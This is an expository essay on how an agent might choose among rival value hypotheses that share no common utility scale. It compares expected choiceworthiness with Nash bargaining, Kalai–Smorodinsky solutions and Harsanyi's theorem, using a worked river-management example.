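# Bargaining and voting among rival value hypotheses when no common utility scale exists

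## Why would an agent want to choose without a common scale of value?

An agent can know every relevant fact about its options and still not know which to take, because it is unsure what makes an outcome good. In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) describe a government deciding whether to tax carbon emissions. Its members know that the tax would make people alive now somewhat poorer and people in the future better off, but they do not know how to weigh one group against the other. More climate science would not resolve this. Philosophers call this moral uncertainty, and since about 2000 they have developed rules for acting under it, several borrowed from the economics of voting and bargaining.

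Designers of artificial agents face the same problem. In reinforcement learning, a system learns to maximize a numerical reward. Someone has to supply the reward function, and often no one can say with confidence which function is right. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) models the designer's true reward function as a random variable because the agent does not know it. Ecoffet and Lehman (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, come closest to the philosophers' problem because their agent holds several ethical theories at once, each with its own reward.

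A *value hypothesis* is a candidate account of what the agent should value (philosophers would usually call it a moral theory). The agent's *credence* in a hypothesis is the probability it assigns to it, and its credences add up to 1. The *menu* is the set of options available in a decision.

Authors differ on what a credence stands for. MacAskill and his co-authors mean a person's degree of belief. Ecoffet and Lehman would let the system's designer fix the credences, or take them from a survey of the people affected. Szabo and Modgil (2026), in *Accounting for Context*, use them as a proxy for the share of a population that endorses each theory. The arithmetic is the same in each case, but it needs a different justification. A rule that is fair to 45 per cent of a population may not be a sensible response to a 45 per cent chance that wildlife is what matters. Most of the theory concerns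 either one morally uncertain person or a group of people who disagree, so applying it to a single artificial agent means extending an argument made for a different case.

The obvious rule treats uncertainty about values just like uncertainty about the weather. For each option, multiply the utility on each hypothesis by the credence in that hypothesis, and add up:

EU(x) = p₁u₁(x) + p₂u₂(x) + … + pₙuₙ(x)

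Here x is an option, pᵢ is the credence in hypothesis i, and uᵢ(x) is the utility of x under that hypothesis. The total is the *expected utility over hypotheses*, and the agent chooses the option with the highest total. Philosophers call this maximizing expected choiceworthiness, where choiceworthiness means the strength of the reasons for an option. The rule is easy to build because, as Ecoffet and Lehman point out, a programmer can use the credence-weighted sum as the reward and train the agent with ordinary reinforcement learning.

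### The river example

Suppose an agent manages a river and must adopt one of three plans. Plan A sends most of the water to the fields, plan C leaves it in the river, and plan B is a compromise. The agent has credence 0.55 in hypothesis 1, that farm output is what matters, and credence 0.45 in hypothesis 2, that wildlife is what matters. The last two columns of the table repeat the calculation with every utility under hypothesis 2 multiplied by 10 and by 100, respectively.

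| Plan | Hypothesis 1: farm output (0.55) | Hypothesis 2: wildlife (0.45) | Expected utility | Hypothesis 2 × 10 | Hypothesis 2 × 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | **5.5** | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| B | 7 | 0.7 | 4.165 | **7** | 35.35 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0.45 | 4.5 | **45** |

A wins on the original numbers, and C wins after multiplication by 100. The compromise B wins for multipliers between about 5.2 and about 28.5. So every plan can win, depending on a number that is not part of the description of the river, the farms or the wildlife.

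Whether anyone is entitled to multiply like this depends on what the utilities mean. The usual answer comes from a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in 1944, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) sets out. It concerns rankings of lotteries, that is, of options that lead to various outcomes with stated probabilities. The theorem requires four things of a ranking:

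- It compares every pair of lotteries.
- It is transitive: if Y is at least as good as X, and Z at least as good as Y, then Z is at least as good as X.
- It is continuous. If Y lies between X and Z, then some lottery between X and Z is exactly as good as Y.
- It satisfies independence, which means that mixing the same third prospect into both sides of a comparison, with the same probability, does not reverse the comparison.

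A ranking with these properties orders options as if by their expected value under some utility function. That function is unique only "up to positive linear transformation" (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Multiplying it by a positive number and adding a constant gives another function that represents the same ranking.

On the wildlife hypothesis, plan B is exactly as good as a lottery with a 70 per cent chance of C and a 30 per cent chance of A. If we write 0 for A and 1 for C, B must get 0.7. If we write 0 and 100, B gets 70, and if we write 1 and 5, B gets 3.8. All three sets of numbers represent the same judgments about every plan and every lottery over the plans. Going from the first set to the second is a change of notation, like converting metres to centimetres.

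Changing the unit in which a hypothesis is measured changes its weight in the sum. Adding a constant to hypothesis 2, by contrast, would do no harm, since it would raise the totals of all three plans by the same amount. Ecoffet and Lehman give the example of one theory measured in "utils" and another in "micro-utils". The second gets far too much weight only because of its unit.

The lotteries cannot also settle the exchange rate between the two hypotheses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains why with an example of two people who rank three holiday destinations in the same order and are both indifferent between the middle one and the same lottery over the other two. One of them may be thrilled by the best destination, while the other finds it merely the least bad. Similarly, in the river example, both hypotheses put plan B 70 per cent of the way from their worst plan to their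 best, but this does not determine whether the whole distance from worst to best matters more for farms or for wildlife.

A rule has *scale invariance* if changing one hypothesis's zero or unit leaves the choice unchanged. Expected utility over hypotheses lacks this property. In *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019) assume that no theory has a privileged zero and that there is no privileged way to compare levels or units between theories. On these assumptions, any set of numbers adds structure that the theories lack and is useful only for illustration, so they look for a scale-invariant rule.

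### Hypotheses that only rank

Both river hypotheses are *cardinal*: their utilities are fixed up to a choice of zero and unit, so ratios of differences are meaningful. On hypothesis 1, the step from C to B is seven thirds as large as the step from B to A, whatever zero and unit we choose. An *ordinal* hypothesis ranks the options but leaves open how much better one is than another, so any numbers in the right order represent it. An ordinal version of the wildlife hypothesis would rank C above B and B above A, but it wouldn't determine whether B is nearly as good as C or hardly better than A, which is what one would want to know when considering B as a compromise.

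Many serious moral views are more like a ranking or classification of acts than a utility function. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* gives the example of Kantian ethics, which sorts acts into those that satisfy the Categorical Imperative and those that violate it, and contains no claim that murder is ten times as wrong as lying. Commonsense morality ranks some wrongs as worse than others but seldom specifies by how much.

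Here the weighted sum fails even within a single hypothesis, because averages are meaningless for numbers that only rank options. The encyclopedia's entry on decision theory compares a fair coin toss between options numbered 2 and 4 with another between options numbered 0 and 5. The averages are 3 and 2.5, so the first toss looks better. But renumbering the top option from 5 to 10 is allowed, since it keeps the order, and it raises the second toss's average to 5, so the second toss now looks better.

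MacAskill and colleagues conclude that the right rule depends on how much information the hypotheses contain. They treat three situations at length: cardinal theories with a common unit, cardinal theories without one, and ordinal theories. An agent can face more than one of these at once if some of its hypotheses contain more information than others. Some views fit none of the three because they leave certain pairs of options unranked. Others handle risk in a way that violates the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions, for instance by considering only the worst case, and Greaves and Cotton-Barratt admit that they do not know how to fit such views into bargaining. They add that expected utility over hypotheses has the same problem.

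### How far agreement goes

An agent can make some choices without a common scale of value. MacAskill and colleagues imagine Jane, who would enjoy foie gras and vegetarian risotto equally. She thinks it most plausible that animal welfare has no moral value, but also finds it plausible that it does. On the first view the dishes are morally equal, and on the second the risotto is better. Foie gras is therefore a *dominated option*, meaning that another option is better on at least one hypothesis and at least as good on all the others. It seems clear that Jane should not order it, whichever view is true. This test compares options only within each hypothesis, so it needs no common unit and also works for ordinal hypotheses.

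In the river example, dominance rules out some lotteries but none of the three plans. A fair coin toss between A and C is worth 5 on hypothesis 1 and 0.5 on hypothesis 2. Plan B is worth 7 and 0.7, so it dominates the toss. The *Pareto frontier*, the set of options and lotteries over them that are not dominated, contains all three plans, every lottery between A and B, and every lottery between B and C. Moving along the frontier always makes things better on one hypothesis and worse on the other, so choosing a point on it requires a further rule.

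Szabo and Modgil question even the ban on dominated options. They describe a small firefighting robot in a burning hospital, in a country under blockade. It can save either an unconscious patient in one room or a stock of scarce insulin in another. Utilitarian reasoning favours the insulin if the blockade lasts, but the robot lacks the time and computing power to predict that reliably. They therefore lower the credence in utilitarianism for saving the insulin but not for saving the patient. They show that when credences vary by action, a broad class of rules, including the weighted sum, can rank one action above another even though every theory ranks them the other way round. They regard this as a version of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds in every subgroup can reverse in the total, and not necessarily as a fault.

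I would not follow them in the river case, because doubt about how long a blockade will last is doubt about a fact, and the utilitarian calculation could include it as a probability. If each hypothesis has a single credence that is above zero and the same for every plan, the weighted sum never selects a dominated option.

### Two ways to respond

One response to the scale problem is to look for a common unit, which some applications may already have. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026), which deals with language models trained on human feedback, treats the reward for an answer as a single random number whose spread might come from an ensemble of reward models. That makes sense if all the models score answers on one scale. A common unit is harder to find between rival moral theories, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reviews three strategies. The first is to find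 something that two theories value equally, such as a unit of welfare, and calibrate on that, but utilitarian and Kantian ethics offer no obvious candidate. The second is to suppose that every theory places its options on a single scale of choiceworthiness, but it is hard to see what evidence could show where a given theory belongs on it. The third is to rescale the theories until they have equal range or equal variance over some set of options, but then one has to defend the choice of set. Makins, in *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty*, proposes instead to value an option by how much the agent desires it on the supposition that a given theory is true.

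If a common unit exists, there is a strong case for using it. MacAskill and colleagues use expected utility over hypotheses by default and depart from it only where the sum has no definite meaning. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt work out the bargaining alternative in detail and tentatively judge it inferior to at least one version of the sum. When only some hypotheses share a unit, Ecoffet and Lehman suggest that the agent first merge those into one combined hypothesis, using the weighted sum, and then apply the other methods to what remains.

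The other response, and the subject here, is to use a rule that needs no common unit. Scale invariance alone is easy to achieve. An agent that acts on the hypothesis in which it has most credence achieves it, and would choose plan A. Some philosophers have thought the scale problem so bad that they recommend this rule. But it ignores the wildlife hypothesis, which has 45 per cent of the agent's credence, even if plan A would be a catastrophe for wildlife and only slightly better than plan B for farms. The rule also depends on how one counts hypotheses. If the farm hypothesis is split into two versions that differ on some point irrelevant to the river, with credence 0.275 each, the wildlife hypothesis becomes the favourite. A rule should therefore also satisfy something like what Ecoffet and Lehman call proportional say, the principle that a hypothesis should have influence in proportion to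 its credence, whatever the scale of its utilities.

Several families of rules aim at this. Nash bargaining treats the hypotheses as parties to a negotiation and selects the option with the largest credence-weighted product of gains over a fallback. Proportional rules divide resources, or the odds in a lottery, by credence. Voting rules for ordinal hypotheses use only the rankings; Borda scoring, for example, counts how many options each option beats. Nash voting, which Ecoffet and Lehman built for learning agents, gives each hypothesis a budget of votes to spend over time. It is named after the Nash equilibrium and is not a form of Nash bargaining. Relative utilitarianism and variance voting fall between the two responses, because they add utilities but first rescale each hypothesis by its own spread over a set of options, which removes the original unit.

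## How does Nash bargaining turn rival hypotheses into one choice?

John Nash devised the rule for people. In *The Bargaining Problem*, Nash (1950) considered two bargainers, such as an employer and a union or two trading nations, who can cooperate in several ways, some better for one and some for the other. He assumed that both are highly rational, equally skilled at bargaining, and aware of each other's preferences, and he asked how much each should expect to get.

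A two-person bargaining problem consists of the set of utility pairs the parties can reach by agreeing, including lotteries over agreements, and the *disagreement point*, the pair of utilities they get if they don't agree. Nash used von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, set each person's zero at the disagreement point, and left the unit of each person's scale arbitrary.

Nash's solution is the agreement with the largest product of gains over the disagreement point. In one of his examples, Bill and Jack barter small objects and have no money. Under the solution, Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat in return for a pen, a toy and a knife, so Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5. The ball is worth 2 to Bill and 1 to Jack, so anyone maximizing the sum of their utilities would leave it with Bill. But handing it over changes the gains from 14 and 4 to 12 and 5, which raises the product from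 56 to 60. If we triple all of Jack's utilities, handing over the ball now increases the sum, while the same bargain as before still has the largest product (180 against 168 if Bill keeps the ball).

### Why the product?

Nash did not start from the product. He started from conditions that a reasonable solution should meet and proved that only the product meets them. Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, lists four:

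- **Pareto optimality:** the solution is not dominated.
- **Symmetry:** if swapping the two parties leaves the problem unchanged, both get the same.
- **Scale invariance:** changing one party's zero or unit does not change the agreement.
- **Contraction consistency:** if some agreements become unavailable but the solution is still available, and the disagreement point has not moved, it remains the solution.

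Bargaining theorists usually call the last condition "independence of irrelevant alternatives". Voting theorists use that name for a different condition, due to Kenneth Arrow.

With equal credences, the river example needs only three of the four axioms. If the disagreement point is zero on both hypotheses and farm output is measured in units of 10, as scale invariance permits, the plans are worth (1, 0) for A, (0.7, 0.7) for B and (0, 1) for C, with farms listed first and wildlife second. Swapping the two numbers in every pair leaves the problem unchanged, so by symmetry the solution must give both hypotheses the same level. B is the only undominated option that does this.

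Most problems are more lopsided than this, and for them Nash needed contraction consistency. His proof runs as follows.

1. Find the point with the largest product of gains and choose units that place it at (1, 1). The largest product is now 1.
2. No available point can have gains that add up to more than 2. If there were one, a lottery giving it a small probability and (1, 1) the rest would have a product above 1.
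3. The whole set therefore lies on one side of the line where gains add up to 2. Enclose it in a larger set that is symmetric between the parties and has this line as its upper edge.
4. In the larger set, symmetry and Pareto optimality select (1, 1).
5. Since (1, 1) was available in the original set, contraction consistency makes it the solution there too.

How much of this carries over to one agent with several hypotheses depends on what the axioms are for. Kıbrıs distinguishes between reading a bargaining rule as a prediction of what negotiators will do and reading it as a recommended compromise, such as an arbitrator might propose. Economists have good support for the predictive reading. In *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*, Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986) analysed parties who take turns making offers and want to settle because they are impatient or because talks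 might break down. As these pressures become negligible, the equilibrium approaches Nash's solution. But value hypotheses don't make offers or become impatient, so only the second reading applies to a single agent, and each axiom must be defended as a basis for recommending a compromise.

Pareto optimality and scale invariance are easy to defend, for the reasons given earlier. Nash described symmetry as equality of bargaining skill, but here it would have to mean that hypotheses with equal credence are treated equally. Contraction consistency is harder to defend. Nash argued that if two people regard a bargain as fair, they should be willing to promise not to pursue certain other bargains, and that the promise should not change what is fair. An agent's hypotheses can't make promises to each other, so the axiom has to be justified by its appeal as a consistency requirement alone.

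### Adding credences

Nash's parties count equally, whereas hypotheses have different credences. According to Kıbrıs, dropping symmetry and keeping the other three axioms leaves a family of weighted Nash rules, in which each party's gain is raised to a fixed power. Economists interpret the powers as bargaining strength. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt use the credences instead, so that the agent chooses the option or lottery x that maximizes

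(u₁(x) − d₁)^p₁ × (u₂(x) − d₂)^p₂ × … × (uₙ(x) − dₙ)^pₙ

Here dᵢ is the level of the disagreement point on hypothesis i, and only options at least as good as the disagreement point on every hypothesis are eligible. Taking logarithms does not change which option comes out on top, so the agent can equally maximize

p₁ log(u₁(x) − d₁) + p₂ log(u₂(x) − d₂) + … + pₙ log(uₙ(x) − dₙ)

The axioms do not require the powers to be credences. One argument for using credences is that we can divide the hypotheses into smaller, equally credible ones. If we have credence 0.55 in farm output and 0.45 in wildlife, we could divide these into twenty hypotheses with credence 0.05 each, eleven that value farm output and nine that value wildlife. Nash's original rule, applied to the twenty, maximizes (farm gain)^11 × (wildlife gain)^9. This is the twentieth power of (farm gain)^0.55 × (wildlife gain)^0.45, the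 product with credences as powers, so maximizing either one selects the same option. The argument works only if the choice should not depend on how finely we divide the hypotheses, which is plausible.

The choice doesn't depend on the units each hypothesis uses for utility. Multiplying every utility under the wildlife hypothesis by 100 also multiplies its disagreement level and every gain by 100. Each option's product then grows by the same factor, 100^0.45, or about 7.9, so the order of the options stays the same. Adding a constant to a hypothesis's utilities has no effect, since the constant drops out of uᵢ − dᵢ. The next table gives the products for the river, with credences 0.55 and 0.45 and disagreement point (0, 0).

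| Option | Farms | Wildlife | Product of gains | Product with wildlife × 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 7 | 0.7 | **2.48** | **19.7** |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A or B, evens | 8.5 | 0.35 | 2.02 | 16.1 |
| B or C, evens | 3.5 | 0.85 | 1.85 | 14.7 |

Expected utility over hypotheses selected A with the original numbers and C after the multiplication by 100, whereas Nash bargaining selects B in both cases.

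Because the rule uses the logarithms of the gains, it weighs percentage changes in them by credence. Moving one percentage point of probability from B to A raises the farm gain by about 0.43 per cent and lowers the wildlife gain by 1 per cent. Weighted by credence, the increase counts for 0.24 and the decrease for 0.45, so the move is a net loss. Moving a point from B to C raises the wildlife gain and lowers the farm gain, and is also a net loss. The first move breaks even when the credence in hypothesis 1 reaches 0.7, and the second when it falls to 0.3. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, who use a rescaled version of the same case, conclude that B beats every other plan and lottery for any credence in between. Above 0.7 the solution shifts gradually towards A. At 0.9 it is a lottery with a two-thirds chance of A and a one-third chance of B.

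Splitting a hypothesis into identical copies doesn't change the choice either, because the copies share its credence. When the farm hypothesis becomes two hypotheses with credence 0.275 each, the farm gain appears twice in the product, and g^0.275 × g^0.275 = g^0.55. Splitting can change the choice under the rule of acting on the most credible hypothesis, as the river example showed, and under Nash's unweighted rule. *Replication invariance of bargaining solutions* (1986) starts from Ehud Kalai's observation that a party can often get more under the unweighted rule by pretending to be two parties. In the river example, three unweighted copies of the farm hypothesis would have three-quarters of the total weight, which is enough to replace B with a lottery that has a one-sixth chance of A.

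### When there is no compromise

Suppose plan B turns out to be unworkable, leaving only A and C. If the agent chooses A with probability q and C otherwise, the gains are 10q and 1 − q. Maximizing 0.55 log(10q) + 0.45 log(1 − q) gives q = 0.55, so the agent should draw lots with a 55 per cent chance of A and a 45 per cent chance of C. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt prove that the chances equal the credences for any two options that two hypotheses rank in opposite ways, provided that the disagreement point consists of the worst available levels.

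The size of the stakes does not affect this result, because without a common unit we cannot compare the distance from best to worst between hypotheses. With the compromise, B, as a third option, we can measure how far down from best to worst each hypothesis places it. B does well because both hypotheses place it only 30 per cent of the way down. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt observe that Nash bargaining tends to favour options like this, which achieve a fairly high proportion of what is attainable on each hypothesis.

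A lottery may seem an odd recommendation for an agent that wants to do the right thing. Nash accepted lotteries between people, noting that a fair bargain might be an agreement to let chance decide who gains. It is less clear what a lottery achieves between hypotheses, only one of which may be correct, and Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider this one of the approach's doubtful features.

### What happens if the hypotheses do not agree?

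Every calculation so far has used a disagreement point of (0, 0). The result can depend heavily on that choice, because a better fallback strengthens a party's position. In *On the Non-Symmetric Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky Bargaining Solutions*, Gerchak (2015) analyses the division of a fixed amount between two parties, where each receives its disagreement level plus a share of the remaining surplus equal to its weight. The same rule applies to the choice between A and C if each hypothesis is measured from 0 at its worst option to 1 at its best. If the farm level at the disagreement point then rises from 0 to 0.2, the probability of A rises from 0.55 to 0.2 + 0.55 × 0.8 = 0.64.

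When a union and an employer bargain, the disagreement point is what would happen if talks failed, and one can investigate that. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt acknowledge that there is no such fact for moral theories, which bargain only metaphorically. They treat the disagreement point as something to choose so that the resulting rule gives satisfactory answers, and they list several candidates. The table below applies four of them to the river example with credences 0.55 and 0.45. The menu in the last column also includes a plan D that ruins the fields and leaves the river dry. D is worth −20 for farms and 0 for wildlife, and A, B and C all dominate it.

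| Disagreement point | Farms, wildlife | Choice from A, B, C | Choice with D on the menu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst available levels | (0, 0) | B | lottery: 55% B, 45% C |
| Worst levels on the Pareto frontier | (0, 0) | B | B |
| Random-dictator lottery | (5.5, 0.45) | B | B |
| Doing nothing, if that means C | (0, 1) | C | C |

Using the worst available levels is simple, but it lets a plan that nobody would choose affect the outcome. Adding plan D lowers the farm level at the disagreement point to −20. Plan C then gives farms a gain of 20, and moving from C to B raises that gain only to 27. Because switching plans now changes the farm gain by a smaller percentage, the solution moves towards wildlife. The 55 per cent in the table matches the credence only by coincidence.

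Greaves and Cotton-Barratt take this kind of effect as a reason to set the fallback at the worst levels on the Pareto frontier, which excludes D. Dominated options then stop affecting the fallback, but it still depends on which undominated options are available. The choice also lacks an independent rationale, because the fact that C is the worst undominated plan for farms does not explain why losses of farm output below C's level should not count.

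The random-dictator lottery draws one hypothesis at random, with probability equal to its credence, and selects the option it ranks highest. In the river case, this gives A with probability 0.55 and C with probability 0.45. The lottery is an attractive baseline because it already gives each hypothesis a chance in proportion to its credence, and any bargain must be at least as good as the lottery according to every hypothesis. But credence now counts twice, through the fallback and through the powers, so B is the solution only when the credence in hypothesis 1 is between about 0.44 and 0.56, instead of between 0.3 and 0.7. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt point out that the lottery is also undefined when a hypothesis ranks two options joint first and the others are not indifferent between them.

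The remaining candidate for the disagreement point is a default not derived from the menu's structure, such as doing nothing or doing whatever is best on non-moral grounds. It may suit an artificial agent with a natural safe action. In the river example, though, doing nothing presumably means leaving the water where it is, which is plan C. Every other plan is worse than C on the wildlife hypothesis, so C is the only eligible option, however small the credence in that hypothesis. Nash excluded such cases by requiring that both parties could gain. A less extreme disagreement point can still favour an improbable hypothesis.

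Even when people bargain, an outside option is not necessarily the right disagreement payoff. Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989), in *An outside option experiment*, criticize economists for routinely treating it as one in Nash's formula. Their strategic analysis predicts that an outside option affects the deal only if a bargainer would actually leave to take it, and in their experiment this prediction did well against the conventional one. A hypothesis cannot leave, so the distinction between outside options and disagreement payoffs does not help identify its fallback.

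Another option is to bargain without a disagreement point fixed in advance. Vartiainen (2007), in *Collective choice with endogenous reference outcome*, extends Nash's four axioms to such problems and shows that they jointly determine a solution and a reference point, the pair that maximizes the Nash product. This would spare the agent's designer an arbitrary choice, but the axioms include symmetry, so the result covers parties of equal weight and would need adapting to unequal credences.

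### The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution

Of Nash's four axioms, contraction consistency has attracted the most criticism. Driesen (2016), in *Bargaining, Conditional Consistency, and Weighted Lexicographic Kalai-Smorodinsky Solutions*, illustrates an objection that Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa raised in 1957. Two parties can divide one unit of utility, and they settle on a half each. Then the options change so that party 2 can get at most a half, while party 1 can still get up to 1. Because the even split is still available, contraction consistency requires them to keep it. Party 2 then gets its maximum while party 1 gets only half of its own, and Luce and Raiffa thought that party 2 would have to settle for less.

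Driesen bases the objection on the psychology of real negotiations, where people's aspirations affect what they accept. Hypotheses have no aspirations in that sense, but Greaves and Cotton-Barratt think the objection has roughly as much merit for moral theories as for people. It can also be stated without psychology. When no common unit exists, one of the few things we can compare across hypotheses is the share of the attainable gain that an option achieves for each, and Nash's solution can make these shares very unequal.

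Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, derive a different solution for two parties from a different set of four axioms. A party's greatest possible gain is the distance from the disagreement point to the highest level it could reach in any agreement that leaves no one below that point. The solution gives both parties the same proportion of their greatest possible gains and makes that proportion as large as possible. In Driesen's example, party 1 gets two-thirds and party 2 one-third. In the river example, with disagreement point (0, 0), the solution is plan B, which provides 70 per cent of the greatest possible gain on each hypothesis. Rescaling a hypothesis does not change these percentages, so the solution is scale invariant.

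The new axiom, *individual monotonicity*, replaces contraction consistency. As Kıbrıs states it, if the set of possible agreements grows and the other parties' highest attainable levels stay the same, a party must not end up worse off. Nash's solution violates it. Suppose engineers find a way to irrigate the fields fully while keeping much of the river alive. This plan, E, is worth 10 for farms and 0.6 for wildlife, so the highest levels are still 10 and 1. With credences of 0.55 and 0.45, Nash bargaining now selects E instead of B. The discovery therefore lowers the wildlife level from 0.7 to 0.6, even though it made farming less harmful to wildlife. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is a lottery with about a 71 per cent chance of E and a 29 per cent chance of C, which raises the levels on both hypotheses, to about 7.1 for farms and 0.71 for wildlife.

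This is a debatable objection to Nash. No plan is better for farms than E, and an agent that thinks farm output is slightly more likely to be what matters has some reason to accept a small loss for wildlife in return. The axiom makes most sense when each party has a claim to a share of any improvement, and a hypothesis may not have such a claim.

A more practical difficulty is that the original Kalai–Smorodinsky solution does not depend on credence. In the river case, it selects B whether the credence in the farm hypothesis is 0.55 or 0.99. *An Asymmetric Kalai-Smorodinsky Solution* (Dubra, 2001) uses a restricted form of contraction consistency to characterize a one-parameter family of asymmetric versions, and credence could set the parameter. One simple version gives each hypothesis a fraction of its greatest possible gain, with the fractions proportional to the credences. With credences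 of 0.55 and 0.45, the solution in the river case becomes a lottery with an 87 per cent chance of B and a 13 per cent chance of A, worth about 7.4 and 0.61.

But this version is sensitive to copies. If we split the farm hypothesis into two identical halves with credence 0.275 each, the ratio between either half and the wildlife hypothesis becomes 27.5 to 45, and the farm level falls from 7.4 to about 4.8. The unweighted solution avoids this problem because two identical hypotheses always achieve the same proportion. *Replication invariance of bargaining solutions* confirms that copies don't affect the unweighted solution under Kalai's definition of copying, but not under a broader definition that lets a party divide its utility between its agents in any way.

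With more than two hypotheses, equal proportions can also be wasteful. Driesen notes that the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is inefficient in a large class of problems. Suppose two hypotheses conflict directly, so that each can get at most half of its greatest gain, while a third concerns something else and could get all of its gain without reducing theirs. Equal proportions would limit the third to half as well. Economists have fixed this with a lexicographic version, which keeps increasing the remaining parties' gains once the worst-off can gain no more.

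Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's study of moral uncertainty does not cover the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. According to *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (Peitler and Schlag, 2024), neither this solution nor Nash's can be interpreted as picking the top option of a single ranking that satisfies the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions, which matters for any comparison with expected utility.

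## How does a bargained choice differ from one that maximizes expected utility?

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved a theorem about a society and its members that seems to leave little room for bargaining. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, credit him with the first compelling arguments for adding up people's well-being, a part of utilitarianism that earlier utilitarians had taken for granted.

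Applied to one agent with several value hypotheses, the theorem has two premises. The first is that the agent's own ranking of options and lotteries satisfies the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions. The second is that the agent respects unanimity: it ranks x at least as high as y whenever every hypothesis does, and strictly higher if at least one of them also ranks x strictly higher. It follows that the agent ranks options by a weighted sum of the hypotheses' utilities.

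1. If two lotteries have the same utility on every hypothesis, unanimity makes the agent indifferent between them. The agent's utility for a lottery therefore depends only on the list of utilities that the hypotheses assign to it.
2. The utility of a lottery is the probability-weighted average of the utilities of its outcomes, both for the agent and on each hypothesis. So if a lottery is halfway between two options on every hypothesis, it must also be halfway between them for the agent.
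3. A function with this property cannot curve. It is a constant plus a weighted sum of the hypotheses' utilities, and the second half of the unanimity premise lets us choose positive weights.

Peitler and Schlag point out that Harsanyi did not identify the weights. The premises do not require the weights to equal the credences, and changing the unit of one hypothesis only changes the weight it needs. The theorem therefore determines the form of the rule but not the exchange rate between farms and wildlife.

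People also dispute what the sum means. A comment on *Harsanyi's simple proof of utilitarianism* summarizes the economist Amartya Sen's objection that Harsanyi never showed that von Neumann–Morgenstern utility measures well-being. A similar doubt arises for value hypotheses, since a utility function built from a ranking of lotteries may not measure how much better one option is than another. Whatever the sum means, an agent that accepts both premises must still choose as if it were maximizing one.

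### Weights that change with the menu

Nash bargaining respects unanimity, and on any given menu its choice does maximize a weighted sum. Suppose x is the Nash choice and the agent moves a tiny probability from x to some other option y. The logarithm of the gain on hypothesis i then changes in proportion to (uᵢ(y) − uᵢ(x)) / (uᵢ(x) − dᵢ). Since x already has the highest credence-weighted sum of logarithms, no such move can raise that sum. If we write

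wᵢ = pᵢ / (uᵢ(x) − dᵢ)

then no option on the menu has a higher total w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ than x.

In the river example, with disagreement point (0, 0), the Nash choice is B, which is worth 7 for farms and 0.7 for wildlife. The weights are 0.55/7 (about 0.079) for farm utility and 0.45/0.7 (about 0.643) for wildlife utility. With these weights, A totals 0.79, B 1 and C 0.64. One unit of wildlife utility counts as much as 8.2 units of farm utility. An agent that multiplied the wildlife utilities by 10 and then maximized expected utility over the hypotheses would use exactly the same rate.

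The difference is that the agent must know the Nash choice before it can calculate the weights, and a different menu can give different weights. The table below shows four menus. Plan E is the improved irrigation scheme, worth 10 and 0.6. Plan A+ is a version of A that yields twice as much for farms, so it is worth 20 and 0.

| Menu | Nash choice | Weight on farms | Weight on wildlife | Farm units per unit of wildlife |
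|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | B | 0.079 | 0.643 | 8.2 |
| A, B, C, E | E | 0.055 | 0.75 | 13.6 |
| A, C | 55% A, 45% C | 0.1 | 1 | 10 |
| A+, C | 55% A+, 45% C | 0.05 | 1 | 20 |

A fixed rate of 10 would fit the first three rows if we treat the lottery in the third as a way of breaking a tie between A and C. It cannot fit the last row, where A+ would be worth twice as much as C at that rate. An agent with a fixed rate of 10 would therefore choose A+ outright, but Nash bargaining gives A+ only a 55 per cent chance because the rate has doubled along with the farm output.

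Cancelling the units in this way also discards some information about what is at stake. In *The Parliamentary Model of Moral Uncertainty*, Greaves considers someone who is 90 per cent confident that eating meat is permissible and slightly preferable to refraining, but has 10 per cent credence that it is seriously wrong. If the two views share a unit, maximizing expected utility over the hypotheses will probably mean refraining. Nash bargaining, with the random-dictator lottery as the disagreement point, leads to eating meat with 90 per cent probability. As with A and C, there is no third option to show how much the choice matters on each view.

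A hypothesis on which every option is equally good causes a worse problem. Its gain is always zero, so every option has a product of zero and the rule can't rank one above another, even if the agent's credence in that hypothesis is tiny. In an expected utility calculation, the same hypothesis adds the same constant to every option's total, so it doesn't affect the choice. Greaves lists this among the open problems for bargaining. Completely indifferent hypotheses could be left out of the product, but a hypothesis on which the options are almost equally good would still count with the full weight of its credence, since its utilities can be rescaled to run from 0 to 1 like any others.

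### Preferring a coin toss

If an agent respects unanimity but does not maximize a weighted sum, Harsanyi's theorem implies that it violates one of the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions. Nash bargaining violates independence.

To illustrate the problem, Peitler (2024), in *Rational Bargaining*, considers an arbitrator who must give a single indivisible item to one of two people. Nash's solution selects a fair coin toss over giving the item outright to either person, so the arbitrator must strictly prefer the toss to both outright awards. But under the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions, the utility of the toss is halfway between the utilities of the two awards, so it cannot exceed both.

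Nash's solution violates independence. Suppose an arbitrator is indifferent between the two awards. Independence requires the arbitrator to remain indifferent when each award is mixed with a one-half chance of giving the item to the first person. After the mixing, one option is still a certain award to the first person, but the other is the coin toss, which Nash's solution ranks higher. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt use essentially this argument to show that Nash bargaining is not equivalent to maximizing expected utility over hypotheses under any choice of units.

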